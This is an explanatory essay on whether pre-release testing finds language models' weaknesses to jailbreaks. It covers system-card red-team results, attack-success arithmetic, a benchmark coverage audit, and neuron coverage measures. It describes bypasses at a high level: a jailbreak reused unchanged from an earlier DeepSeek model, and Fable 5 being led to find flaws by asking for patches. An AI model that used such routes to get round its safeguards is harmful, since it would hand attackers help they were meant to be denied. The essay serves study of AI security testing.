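# Is pre-release testing of language models good enough to find their weaknesses to malicious attack?

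## How language models are tested before release

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text in reply to text. A model that can explain a chemistry lesson may also be able to explain how to make a poison, so developers train their models to refuse some requests. Before each release, they test how well the refusals hold against people who want to get around them. Researchers disagree about how good that testing is, partly over numbers and partly over what a test should measure. Both disagreements depend on how a model works and what testers do with it in the weeks before release.

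### How a model writes, and how it learns to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program then picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". After "My favorite color is", it is spread over a dozen candidates, so two runs of the same prompt can produce different outputs. In *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) list this variation among the reasons ordinary software testing fits language models badly, since a tester cannot just compare the output with a single correct answer.

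A language model uses billions of numbers called weights to calculate the probability of each possible next word. Training sets these weights, first on a large amount of text and then on examples of good behavior. Models mostly learn to refuse requests in the second stage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the kind they prefer more likely. In constitutional AI, the developer writes principles and trains the model to follow them. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) credits both methods with making everyday use much safer, but notes that carefully built prompts still get past them.

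This training makes the model more likely to refuse the harmful requests it was trained on and, the developer hopes, others like them. Refusal is only a tendency, because the program contains no explicit rule to refuse harmful requests.

Developers combine a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests with other safeguards. OpenAI describes three layers: trained refusals, classifiers (separate programs that flag dangerous exchanges), and a search for abuse after it has happened. A test can therefore target the model alone or the model with all its safeguards, and the results can be very different.

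### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. The input may be one prompt or a long conversation. A narrow jailbreak gets an answer to one question, and the attacker must start again for the next. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests and give the attacker something close to a model without safeguards.

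People disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic said it was not a real one. Such disputes are hard to settle with a yes-or-no definition, and Anthropic now grades jailbreaks instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later model Claude Fable 5.1 contains a scale with four axes: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond what they could already do, how many distinct tasks it works on, how much human effort it takes to turn the output into an attack, and how easily an attacker can get the technique. A "critical" jailbreak scores as dangerous on all four.

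### What developers do before a release

The easiest test to run is a fixed benchmark, a list of harmful prompts that stays the same from model to model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "static" jailbreak tests of this kind separately from attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing to check that the fixes still work. Fixed lists make it easy to compare models. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers have no reason to limit themselves to the prompts on the list.

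Red teams are people or programs that attack a model to find its weaknesses. They can use adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model and its safeguards. Developers have their own red teams and hire outside ones, and much of the work is now automated, with one language model writing attacks on another.

Outside testers often have little time. SecureBio, an organization that studies biological risks, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and the public got it on November 17. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that the testers delivered their first findings after four days. With the classifiers switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused the requests in one of their biology benchmarks, although earlier OpenAI models had refused them under the same condition. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused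 every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only those variants would have missed the fault. This is decent evidence that outside testing can change a model before release. However, SecureBio received the updated configurations on November 6, and its final report was due a week later.

Governments also test models. In the United States, OpenAI has had the federal testing center CAISI red-team the security of its agents, which are models that act through software tools. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluates new models, but readers have to check what each evaluation measures. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI switched off the cyber safeguards to find out the most the models could do. Such results measure the models' capabilities, but not how hard it would be for a member of the public to gain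 access to them.

The EU AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce those risks. A model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act itself doesn't set a minimum number of attacks to test or a maximum rate at which they may succeed.

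### The safeguard tests of Claude Fable 5.1

Developers report the tests of a new model in a document called a system card. The card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, is a good example because it gives hours and request counts for some of the model's outside testing. Anthropic has since released a successor, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Anthropic ran one group of tests on the model without its production classifiers. The tests used single harmful prompts, borderline prompts, harmless prompts (to catch needless refusals), and conversations in which a simulated user gradually steers toward something harmful. The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, and performed about as well as its predecessor in the longer conversations.

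In a second group of tests, limited to cybersecurity, Anthropic tested the safeguards as users would encounter them. It first measured what share of a set of harmful exchanges the classifiers flagged, and the classifiers scored at the top of the scale. It then tested the model with an automated attacker, a language model without refusal training that imitated a human red-teamer. The attacker could call Fable 5.1 up to 400 times per session, learned when the safeguards had blocked it, and could return to an earlier point and try something else. Each task had a concrete goal and an automatic check of whether the attacker had reached it. Over eight runs, Fable 5.1 proved about as robust as Fable 5, though this measures its robustness only relative to that model.

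Trajectory Labs, one of the outside red teams, then spent roughly 74 hours, about two working weeks for one person, testing the model with more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 candidate breaks, but Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that in all 11 the model had given only help that company policy allows. Four of those sessions still ended with a working exploit, after a second, weaker model supplied the decisive steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little, but the card reports no run of the weaker model by itself.

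Another firm, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. A third firm, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to try to get answers to 200 questions. Half were plainly harmful and half were "dual-use", meaning that the answer helps both defenders and attackers. The automated attacker got useful information on two questions, both dual-use.

Anthropic concluded from this testing that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak", and said it does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust. This is a careful claim that reports only what testers found, so its value depends on how thoroughly they searched.

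### One success rate, counted two ways

Testers usually summarize such a search by its attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that get the model to comply. Anthropic counts questions rather than attempts in Gray Swan's result of 2 in 200, or 1 percent, so that figure is not an attack success rate. The two measures can differ enormously.

If a tester tries 200 harmful requests once each and two succeed, the attack success rate is 1 percent. If an attacker can then repeat every request as often as they like, how many requests eventually succeed depends on why those two did. Every request may have the same independent 1 percent chance on each try, because the model draws its tokens at random. In that case, the chance that a given request succeeds at least once in *k* tries is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. Alternatively, the two requests may hit a real gap and succeed every time, while the other 198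 never do.

| Tries per request | Requests that succeed at least once, if all are equally weak | Requests that succeed at least once, if two are weak and 198 are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 200 (1%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| 10 | about 19 (10%) | 2 (1%) |
| 100 | about 127 (63%) | 2 (1%) |
| 400 | about 196 (98%) | 2 (1%) |

Real models presumably fall somewhere between the columns, since some requests are harder than others and attackers learn from blocked attempts. The success rate per attempt is the same in both columns. At 100 tries per request, the tester makes 20,000 attempts, and about 200 of them succeed in either case, which is again 1 percent. Readers can learn little from a published rate unless they know how many tries each request got and whether the tester counted attempts or requests.

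Testers must also decide what counts as a successful attack, because a model may appear to comply and then produce something vague or wrong. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a red-team study of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, used automated attacks covering 7,826 harmful requests and had a panel of three judge models vote again on every apparent success. Both models resisted most of the attacks, but the researchers judged the remaining vulnerability to be larger than the overall averages suggest.

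### Inside the model

The jailbreak tests described so far are black-box tests, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box tests also examine the values the model computes in between. According to Ma and colleagues, testers typically treat the model as a black box. One reason is that developers of closed models rarely let outsiders see the weights, though anyone can examine the internals of a model whose weights are public. Anthropic included white-box analyses in the Fable 5.1 card, but in the chapter on the model's own conduct, separate from the red-team attacks. OpenAI already uses classifiers that read a model's internal values to detect cyber abuse.

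Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, and the parts of that design produce their internal values. The program first turns each token into a list of numbers, several thousand long in a large model. The lists then pass through a stack of transformer blocks, which share a design but have different weights. Each block has two main layers. The attention layer lets each token's list draw on the lists for earlier tokens, so the list for "it" can pick up information from the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then processes each token's list separately. The list that one layer passes to the next is called a hidden state, and the program uses the last hidden state to compute the probabilities for the next token.

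MLP layers consist of neurons, which are small calculations and have little to do with brain cells. A neuron multiplies each number in the incoming hidden state by its own weight, adds up the products, and applies a fixed function to the total. The simplest such function replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. For example, if a toy hidden state is 0.5, −1 and 2, and a neuron's weights are 2, 1 and 0.5, the total is 1 − 1 + 1, so the activation is 1. On a different prompt, the total might be −3 and the activation 0. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020 and which is small by present standards, has 96 blocks with 49,152 MLP neurons each. In total, about 4.7 million neurons each compute an activation for every token.

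### Coverage in ordinary software

Programmers had the problem of deciding when they had tested enough long before language models existed. They call it test adequacy, and a common aid is a coverage criterion, a rule that scores how much of a program the test suite (the set of test inputs) has exercised. Here is a ten-line program that prices tickets and is supposed to give groups of ten or more a tenth off:

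```
 1  def ticket_price(age, group_size):
 2      price = 20
 3      if age < 18:
 4          price = 10
 5      total = price * group_size
 6      if group_size >= 10:
 7          discount = total * 10
 8          total = total - discount
 9      total = round(total, 2)
10      return total
```

A tester checks the price for one adult and then for two twelve-year-olds. Both times the price is 20, which is correct. But neither test runs line 7 or line 8, so statement coverage, the share of lines that at least one test has run, is 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. The error is in line 7, which multiplies by 10 instead of 0.1, so a group of ten adults would get a price of minus 1,800.

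A third test, with a group of ten, brings coverage to 100 percent and exposes the mistake in line 7. Once that line is fixed, all ten lines run and all three tests pass, but the program still produces a negative price for a group size of −1, because nobody thought to forbid it. Coverage is therefore a reliable way to find untested code, but much weaker evidence that a program works.

Traditional code coverage criteria do not carry over directly to a transformer. Its refusals are not controlled by an "if" statement that a tester could find and trigger, and a single harmless prompt runs nearly all of the code that generates text. Statement coverage would therefore be close to 100 percent before anyone had typed a harmful request. Ma and colleagues see limited use for the traditional criteria and suggest measuring how varied the prompts and outputs are. Other researchers still measure coverage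 inside the model, but instead of lines of code they count neurons whose activation rises above a set threshold in at least one test.

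## Does a jailbreak found after release show that testing failed?

People regularly find jailbreaks in models that developers have already tested and released. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) blame the testing. They write in their abstract that language models behave abnormally under malicious attack, and that this vulnerability points to "the widespread inadequacy of pre-release testing". They say testers rely mostly on black-box benchmarks, yet jailbreaks keep appearing. They therefore want testers to look inside the model, as they do in their own experiments by counting neurons.

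### The missing premise

In its short form, the argument has one premise (released models misbehave under attack) and one conclusion (developers test them inadequately). Something has to connect the two. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Many released models have weaknesses that attackers can use.
2. If developers had tested these models adequately, they would have found the weaknesses and repaired them before release.
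3. Therefore, developers did not test these models adequately.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The doubtful premise is the one about what adequate testing would have achieved, which Zhou and colleagues never state.

The argument's strength depends on what "adequately" means. If it means that testers find every weakness, the conclusion is true but not much of a criticism, because hardly any complex software has ever been tested that well. Even the ten-line ticket program still had an error after its tests had run every line. If it means testing as well as a competent team can in the few weeks before a release, the conclusion is a serious charge, but the premise is false for any weakness that takes longer to find. The argument is therefore strongest for weaknesses that testers can find quickly.

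The premise also assumes that developers repair what testers find, and that everyone agrees on what counts as a weakness. Either assumption can fail, so a jailbreak that turns up after release has at least four possible explanations:

| Explanation | What happened before release | What might have prevented the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Not tested | Nobody tried this kind of attack on the model | Running tests that already exist |
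| Missed | Testers looked for such weaknesses and did not find this one | Better tests, or more of them |
| Released anyway | Testers found the weakness and the developer did not repair it | A repair, or a later release |
| Disputed | People disagree about whether the behavior is a weakness | Agreement on what the model should refuse |

Only a missed weakness is evidence that testing cannot detect attacks. Outsiders usually see the jailbreak but not the developer's test records, so they often have to guess whether testing missed the weakness.

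### An attack that took fifteen minutes

The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested whether that model would refuse harmful requests. They did the work for FAR.AI, a non-profit that red-teams models. They began with plain requests for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, all of which the model refused.

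They then tried three jailbreaks through DeepSeek's official programming interface. One worked every time and the other two worked on 99.6 percent of requests. Success rates ranged from 98 to 100 percent across the subject areas. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so attackers would not have received vague or broken answers.

These jailbreaks took little work. Struppek and colleagues put the attacker's effort at 45 minutes for one and 150 minutes for another. The jailbreak that always worked took about 15 minutes, because somebody had already written it for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared it on social media, and it worked on the new model unchanged.

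A tester could have found this weakness by trying the old jailbreak on the new model, as OpenAI does with jailbreaks from earlier rounds. The case is evidence that DeepSeek's testing or repairs were inadequate, but not that testing has trouble detecting such attacks.

It is less clear what DeepSeek did before the release. The contents list of its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), includes sections on Chinese writing, search and coding, but none on safety or jailbreak testing. Developers can run tests without publishing them, so DeepSeek may have known about the weakness and released the model anyway. Or it may have tested only plain requests, in which case the model would have scored perfectly even though anyone could break it in a quarter of an hour. The most natural reading is that DeepSeek did no safety testing, but the evidence doesn't rule out the other two possibilities.

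The omission matters more for a model with public weights. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can add a classifier the day after someone reports a jailbreak, but DeepSeek cannot patch the copies people have already downloaded.

Other developers besides DeepSeek have this problem. In July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues) tested four leading models with combinations of 67 attack techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded more than 75 percent of the time in at least one of five areas of misuse.

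| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

According to Timm and colleagues, xAI and Google, the developers of the two weaker models, could have prevented these jailbreaks with methods that other companies already use and have described publicly. If so, the limits of testing can't explain the difference between the models. Either the two companies did not try such combinations before release, or they did and didn't fix the weaknesses they found.

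### What public benchmarks leave out

Those are failures of particular developers. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined which kinds of attack the field's public benchmarks leave untested. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, they drew up a grid of known attacks and checked how much of it three benchmarks cover. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviors and 18 methods for getting a model to produce them. InjecAgent (1,054 cases) and AgentDojo (629) test agents against indirect injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page.

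Iyer and colleagues started with 932 papers published between 2023 and the first half of 2026 in a database of research on attacks. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro list the attacks in each paper, leaving out those that require tampering with a model's training. This produced 6,366 mentions. Many were duplicates, since researchers use different names for the same attack (one popular attack had 29). Merging the duplicates left 2,521 distinct attacks.

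The researchers then listed 507 types of attack and sorted the attacks by type. The papers contained examples of 401 types. The researchers added the other 106 because the wider security literature described them or because they seemed possible in principle.

Finally, they placed the 507 types in a grid of four rows and six columns. The rows are the attacker's targets, which they took from STRIDE, a checklist of six threats that software engineers use. They dropped two of the six, spoofing and repudiation, as irrelevant to attacks on a running model. The first two rows are harmful output and hijacked tools. An attack belongs under harmful output if it succeeds once the model writes something harmful, such as the code of a virus, and under hijacked tools if the model has to do something, such as run the code.

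The columns are the defenses that an attack gets past:

- **Instructions:** the model's rules about whose instructions take priority.
- **Persuasion:** the model's training to refuse.
- **Obfuscation:** filters that screen the input.
- **Other media:** safeguards that work only on text, which images or sound can avoid.
- **Indirect injection:** the boundary between the user's instructions and outside material.
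- **Model internals:** protections for the model's own calculations.

Each cell in the table shows the number of attack types and the benchmarks that cover it (H for HarmBench, I for InjecAgent and A for AgentDojo).

| Target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Other media | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78 (H, partly) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H, partly) | 0 | 13 |
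| Hijacked tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Leaked information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Disrupted service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The three benchmarks cover 6 of the 24 cells (25 percent), four fully and two partly. Iyer and colleagues count a cell as fully covered if a benchmark has at least five methods for it or a dedicated set of tests, and as partly covered if the benchmark has one to four methods for it. Counting only fully covered cells lowers the share to 17 percent. Three more public benchmarks (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT) cover no additional cells.

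Iyer and colleagues also say that the three benchmarks have no cells in common, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover exactly the same two cells. Only HarmBench has no overlap with the others, because it covers only cells in the top row and they cover none there. The lack of overlap is between tests of chatbots and tests of agents, which people unsurprisingly built for different purposes.

One of the six covered cells contains no attack types. Two benchmarks test whether planted instructions can make an agent leak information, but the researchers list that combination as missing from the literature they collected. This suggests that the borders between cells are somewhat arbitrary. Two experts checked 200 of Gemini's classifications and accepted 92 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 classified the same 200 attacks and chose the same row as Gemini 94.5 percent of the time, but the same cell only 80.5 percent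 of the time. The researchers placed the benchmarks in the grid by reading their documentation, so Gemini's mistakes should affect the numbers in the cells more than the number of cells covered.

Coverage looks much better when measured by attack type, because the six covered cells contain 409 of the 507 types, or about 80 percent. Iyer and colleagues prefer the figure of 25 percent, which counts every cell equally, because the number of types in a cell partly reflects how much researchers have studied it. A neglected threat would have few entries, so a weighted score would hide the gap. This objection is fair, but equal weights are also hard to defend because they make the single type of obfuscation attack that disrupts service count as much as the 125 types that produce harmful output. Neither percentage measures how much danger the benchmarks miss, since that would require knowing how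 often attackers use each type and how much damage it does.

Jailbreaks for harmful answers belong in the top row, where the benchmarks' coverage is better whether measured by cells or by attack types. HarmBench covers four of the row's six cells, and those four contain 364 of its 377 attack types, or 97 percent. The biggest gaps are elsewhere. No benchmark in the audit tests for disrupted service, although one published attack made models produce up to 46 times as many tokens as normal. A benchmark that only checks whether the answer is harmful would not detect this attack, because the answer can be correct.

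The top row still has a gap in the column for model internals. On AdvBench's harmful requests, one attack that interferes with the model's calculations succeeded 96 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a well-known attack that the benchmarks include. Also, a cell with 125 attack types counts as fully covered with only five methods, so a model can pass the benchmark and still fail against a method that is not in it.

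Testers also can't close the gaps by pooling all the benchmarks into one score. *MechAudit-40* (2026), a study of 40 ways to attack language models, warns against combining results on refused requests with results on hijacked tools, because the benchmarks measure different kinds of failure. A single attack success rate for all of them would have no clear meaning.

The audit is good evidence that the public benchmarks leave large areas untested. A developer that relied on them alone would release models without testing them against many known kinds of attack. The audit does not show that the large laboratories do this. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that private test suites may cover more cells of the grid, and Anthropic's automated attacks on Fable 5.1 and CAISI's red-teaming of OpenAI's agents suggest that some do. Nobody outside the laboratories can fill in the grid for their private tests,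 because system cards describe only some of those tests.

### Weaknesses that developers know about

Some jailbreaks that work after release exploit weaknesses that testing detected but developers did not fix. AISI, for example, has found jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and developers release such systems anyway. This can be defensible if the jailbreak is hard to find or gives only minor help.

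In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Google says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. In his experience, developers listen to its findings but dispute how severe they are, set their own timetable for repairs, and don't promise to act.

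Independent researchers have less influence. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak for one of its models, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step help with a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This weakens the assumption that developers repair the weaknesses they are told about, though it does not show what xAI found before release, because the model was already in use.

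Developers may also have a reason not to write down what they know. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of a model's risks could later help people sue the developer for negligence. If that discourages record-keeping, outsiders will find it even harder to tell whether the developer knew about a weakness or nobody tested for it.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

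People sometimes disagree about whether there was a weakness to find. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company's staff, the US government, AISI and private firms had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

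Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around part of the safeguards. Fable 5 refused to review software for security problems, but it wrote patches when the researchers asked for repairs instead (Kahn, 2026, *'Fix this code'*). A model has to find a flaw to patch it, so an attacker could use the same approach to look for flaws to exploit.

The government acted within a day of hearing about this. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of June 11. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government then gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no further details.

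That afternoon, Anthropic received an order placing the models under export controls. The order barred access by all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The suspension lasted nearly three weeks. On June 26 the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for its models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the option of restoring the controls.

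Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers used the bypass to get Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work and to none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

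Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, went further. Anthropic had asked her to review Amazon's report before the government acted. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the findings "should never have triggered an export control". The researchers had used software with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws, and they needed several manual steps to turn the model's answers into scripts that tested the patches. She does not consider this a bypass, because defenders need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and test the fix. About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter against the controls, but she says the others had not read Amazon's report.

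The government's case is known mostly through anonymous officials. One told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they did not meet the standard Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the controls would not have been necessary if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

Anthropic's comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, which weaker models could also find. It is reasonable to worry that the same approach might have got more from Fable 5 on harder software, where the underlying model's extra ability would matter. But the published accounts contain no demonstration of this, and the worry alone is weaker evidence than a demonstration would be.

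Whether the safeguards failed depends on their purpose, and by Anthropic's standard they did their main job. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and says the bypass reached into the margin but not the dangerous behavior beyond it.

But Fable 5 had refused to look for the same flaws when the researchers asked directly, and Anthropic lists finding vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests that its classifiers are supposed to block. So the bypass looks like a real jailbreak rather than a misunderstanding, though a narrow one with little evidence of harm. A jailbreak like that is a poor reason to withdraw a model from all its users.

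Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it admits that the classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Her first prediction was wrong if "fix" means blocking this technique, but her second was right. Anthropic doesn't say how many more harmless requests it now blocks, so it is hard to judge whether the change was worthwhile.

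The company also used the episode to propose the four-part severity scale that later appeared in the Fable 5.1 system card. An agreed scale would let developers and governments decide before a release which jailbreaks are serious enough to stop it, though some disputes would remain.

### When testers look and find nothing

If Amazon's bypass counts as a failure, testing may also have missed a weakness. Anthropic had not blocked a simple change in the wording of a request, despite thousands of hours of test attacks. But the testers may have found the behavior and considered it too minor to matter. Anthropic's main claim was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and a narrow one does not contradict that.

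GPT-5.6 Sol is a clearer example. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it in 1,500 combinations. But on August 3, 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that got the same model to help with cyberattacks. Unless OpenAI changed the safeguards between the two attacks, the combinations missed an existing weakness. FAR.AI ran its tests after the release, but a developer that ran them beforehand could also have found no universal jailbreak.

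Even this shows only the limits of one method. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out adaptive attacks, which often take more resources and might have found the jailbreak. To show that testing cannot detect a weakness, someone would have to show that every method a developer could reasonably use would miss it.

If a tester finds nothing, the model may be sound, or the attacks may have been too similar to one another to reach its weak points. The number of attempts doesn't show which is true, because 1,500 variations on a few ideas may test the model less thoroughly than 100 very different attacks. Zhou and colleagues hope that measurements inside the model can help testers tell the difference.

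## The case for measuring how much of the network the tests exercise

Two prompts with very different wording may produce nearly the same activations, so testers can't judge how varied their attacks are just by reading them. Structural coverage instead records which parts of the network the tests have used. Researchers have worked on it since 2017, at first for image classifiers. Zhou and colleagues took the criteria for their jailbreak study from the earlier work.

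### The argument for coverage

For ordinary software, the argument is hard to dispute, because a test cannot expose a fault in a line it never runs. Some safety standards therefore set a minimum for coverage. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu et al., 2018) cites a space-engineering standard that requires 100 percent statement coverage for two levels of critical software.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) extended the argument to neural networks with two examples. The first is a program that fails only when its input is one particular 32-bit number, so a random 32-bit input has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of exposing the bug. The second is a simplified network that sorts pictures into cars and faces and has neurons for features such as "nose" and "red". If it mistakes a face with a red nose for a car, random photographs will hardly ever reveal the error, because few of them show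 such a face. Pei and colleagues conclude that testers should look for inputs that activate the neurons their tests have missed.

The case for measuring coverage is partly statistical. A coverage criterion sorts inputs into groups by the internal state they produce. Ma and colleagues argue in *DeepGauge* that tests spread over many groups are more likely to find different defects than the same number of tests from one group.

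Testers could also use a coverage measurement to decide what to try next, since it identifies the neurons that no attack has activated. A developer could publish its coverage score without revealing its attack prompts, which would give outsiders at least some information about private tests.

As with ordinary programs, the argument is strongest when it claims only that low coverage is a warning, without treating high coverage as proof of safety. *DeepGauge* says that raising coverage does not necessarily expose new defects, in programs or in networks. Even the claim about low coverage depends on counting the right parts of the network, because a low score is not a warning if untested neurons have little to do with untested behavior.

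### Counting active neurons

Most coverage criteria fit one general formula, which Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, set out for language models. The tester divides the network into *n* units, gives each unit a score φ for what it did during the tests, and averages the scores:

coverage = [φ(unit 1) + φ(unit 2) + … + φ(unit *n*)] / *n*

Neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced, is the simplest case. Each unit is one neuron, which scores 1 if its activation exceeds a threshold *t* on at least one test and 0 otherwise. (In their printed formula, the neuron must exceed the threshold on every test, but in their experiments one test is enough.) In a language model, a single token can cover a neuron.

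The tester must also decide what to count as a neuron. Ren and colleagues count outputs of both the attention and MLP layers. A tester who counted only MLP neurons would get a different total and probably a different percentage for the same prompts.

Pei and colleagues found that neuron coverage shows differences that code coverage misses. They ran ten random inputs through each of 15 networks, which classified images, steered cars or detected malicious files. The ten inputs ran every line of code in all 15 networks, but neuron coverage never went above 34 percent, and for the three largest image classifiers it was between 0.3 and 1.5 percent. In a network that reads handwritten digits, a typical image activated about 84 of the 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, while two images of different digits shared 46.

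They then built a tool that alters an input until networks trained for the same job give different outputs and a previously inactive neuron becomes active. It found thousands of errors. For example, one self-driving car network correctly steered left on one image but turned right into a guardrail when the tool darkened the image slightly.

It is less clear how much of this success was due to coverage. Pei and colleagues ran the tool on digits three times with the coverage goal and three times without it. With the goal, the altered images differed more from the originals (by 283 instead of 238 on their scale in the first pair of runs), but the tool found fewer disagreements each time (776 instead of 871 in that pair). They argue that the number of disagreements is a poor measure, since a hundred disagreements over small variations of one image may all have the same cause. This is reasonable,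 but they measured variety by how much the pixels changed, and two images can differ in many pixels and still expose the same fault. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that coverage uncovers more kinds of fault, though it is decent evidence that coverage makes a search more varied.

### Ranges and rankings

A year later, *DeepGauge* criticized neuron coverage for using one threshold for all neurons. Some neurons normally produce large values and others small ones, so a neuron that rarely rises above 0.1 will look untested at a threshold of 0.5 however many tests are run. Ma and colleagues also found that neuron coverage was almost the same for ordinary test images as for adversarial ones, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the network misread them.

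Their alternative is to find out what is normal for each neuron. The tester runs the training data through the network and records the lowest and highest activation of every neuron. Three criteria use these ranges:

- k-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range into *k* equal sections and counts the sections that at least one test has reached. The score is sections reached / (*k* × number of neurons).
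- Boundary coverage counts how often the tests have pushed a neuron outside its range. Each neuron has two ends to pass, so the score is ends passed / (2 × number of neurons).
- Strong activation coverage counts only the upper ends. The score is neurons that have exceeded their range / number of neurons.

Two more criteria rank the neurons within each layer, so they need no ranges. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that are among the *k* most active in their layer on at least one test. On each test, the *k* most active neurons from every layer together form a pattern, and top-k neuron patterns is the number of different patterns the tests produce.

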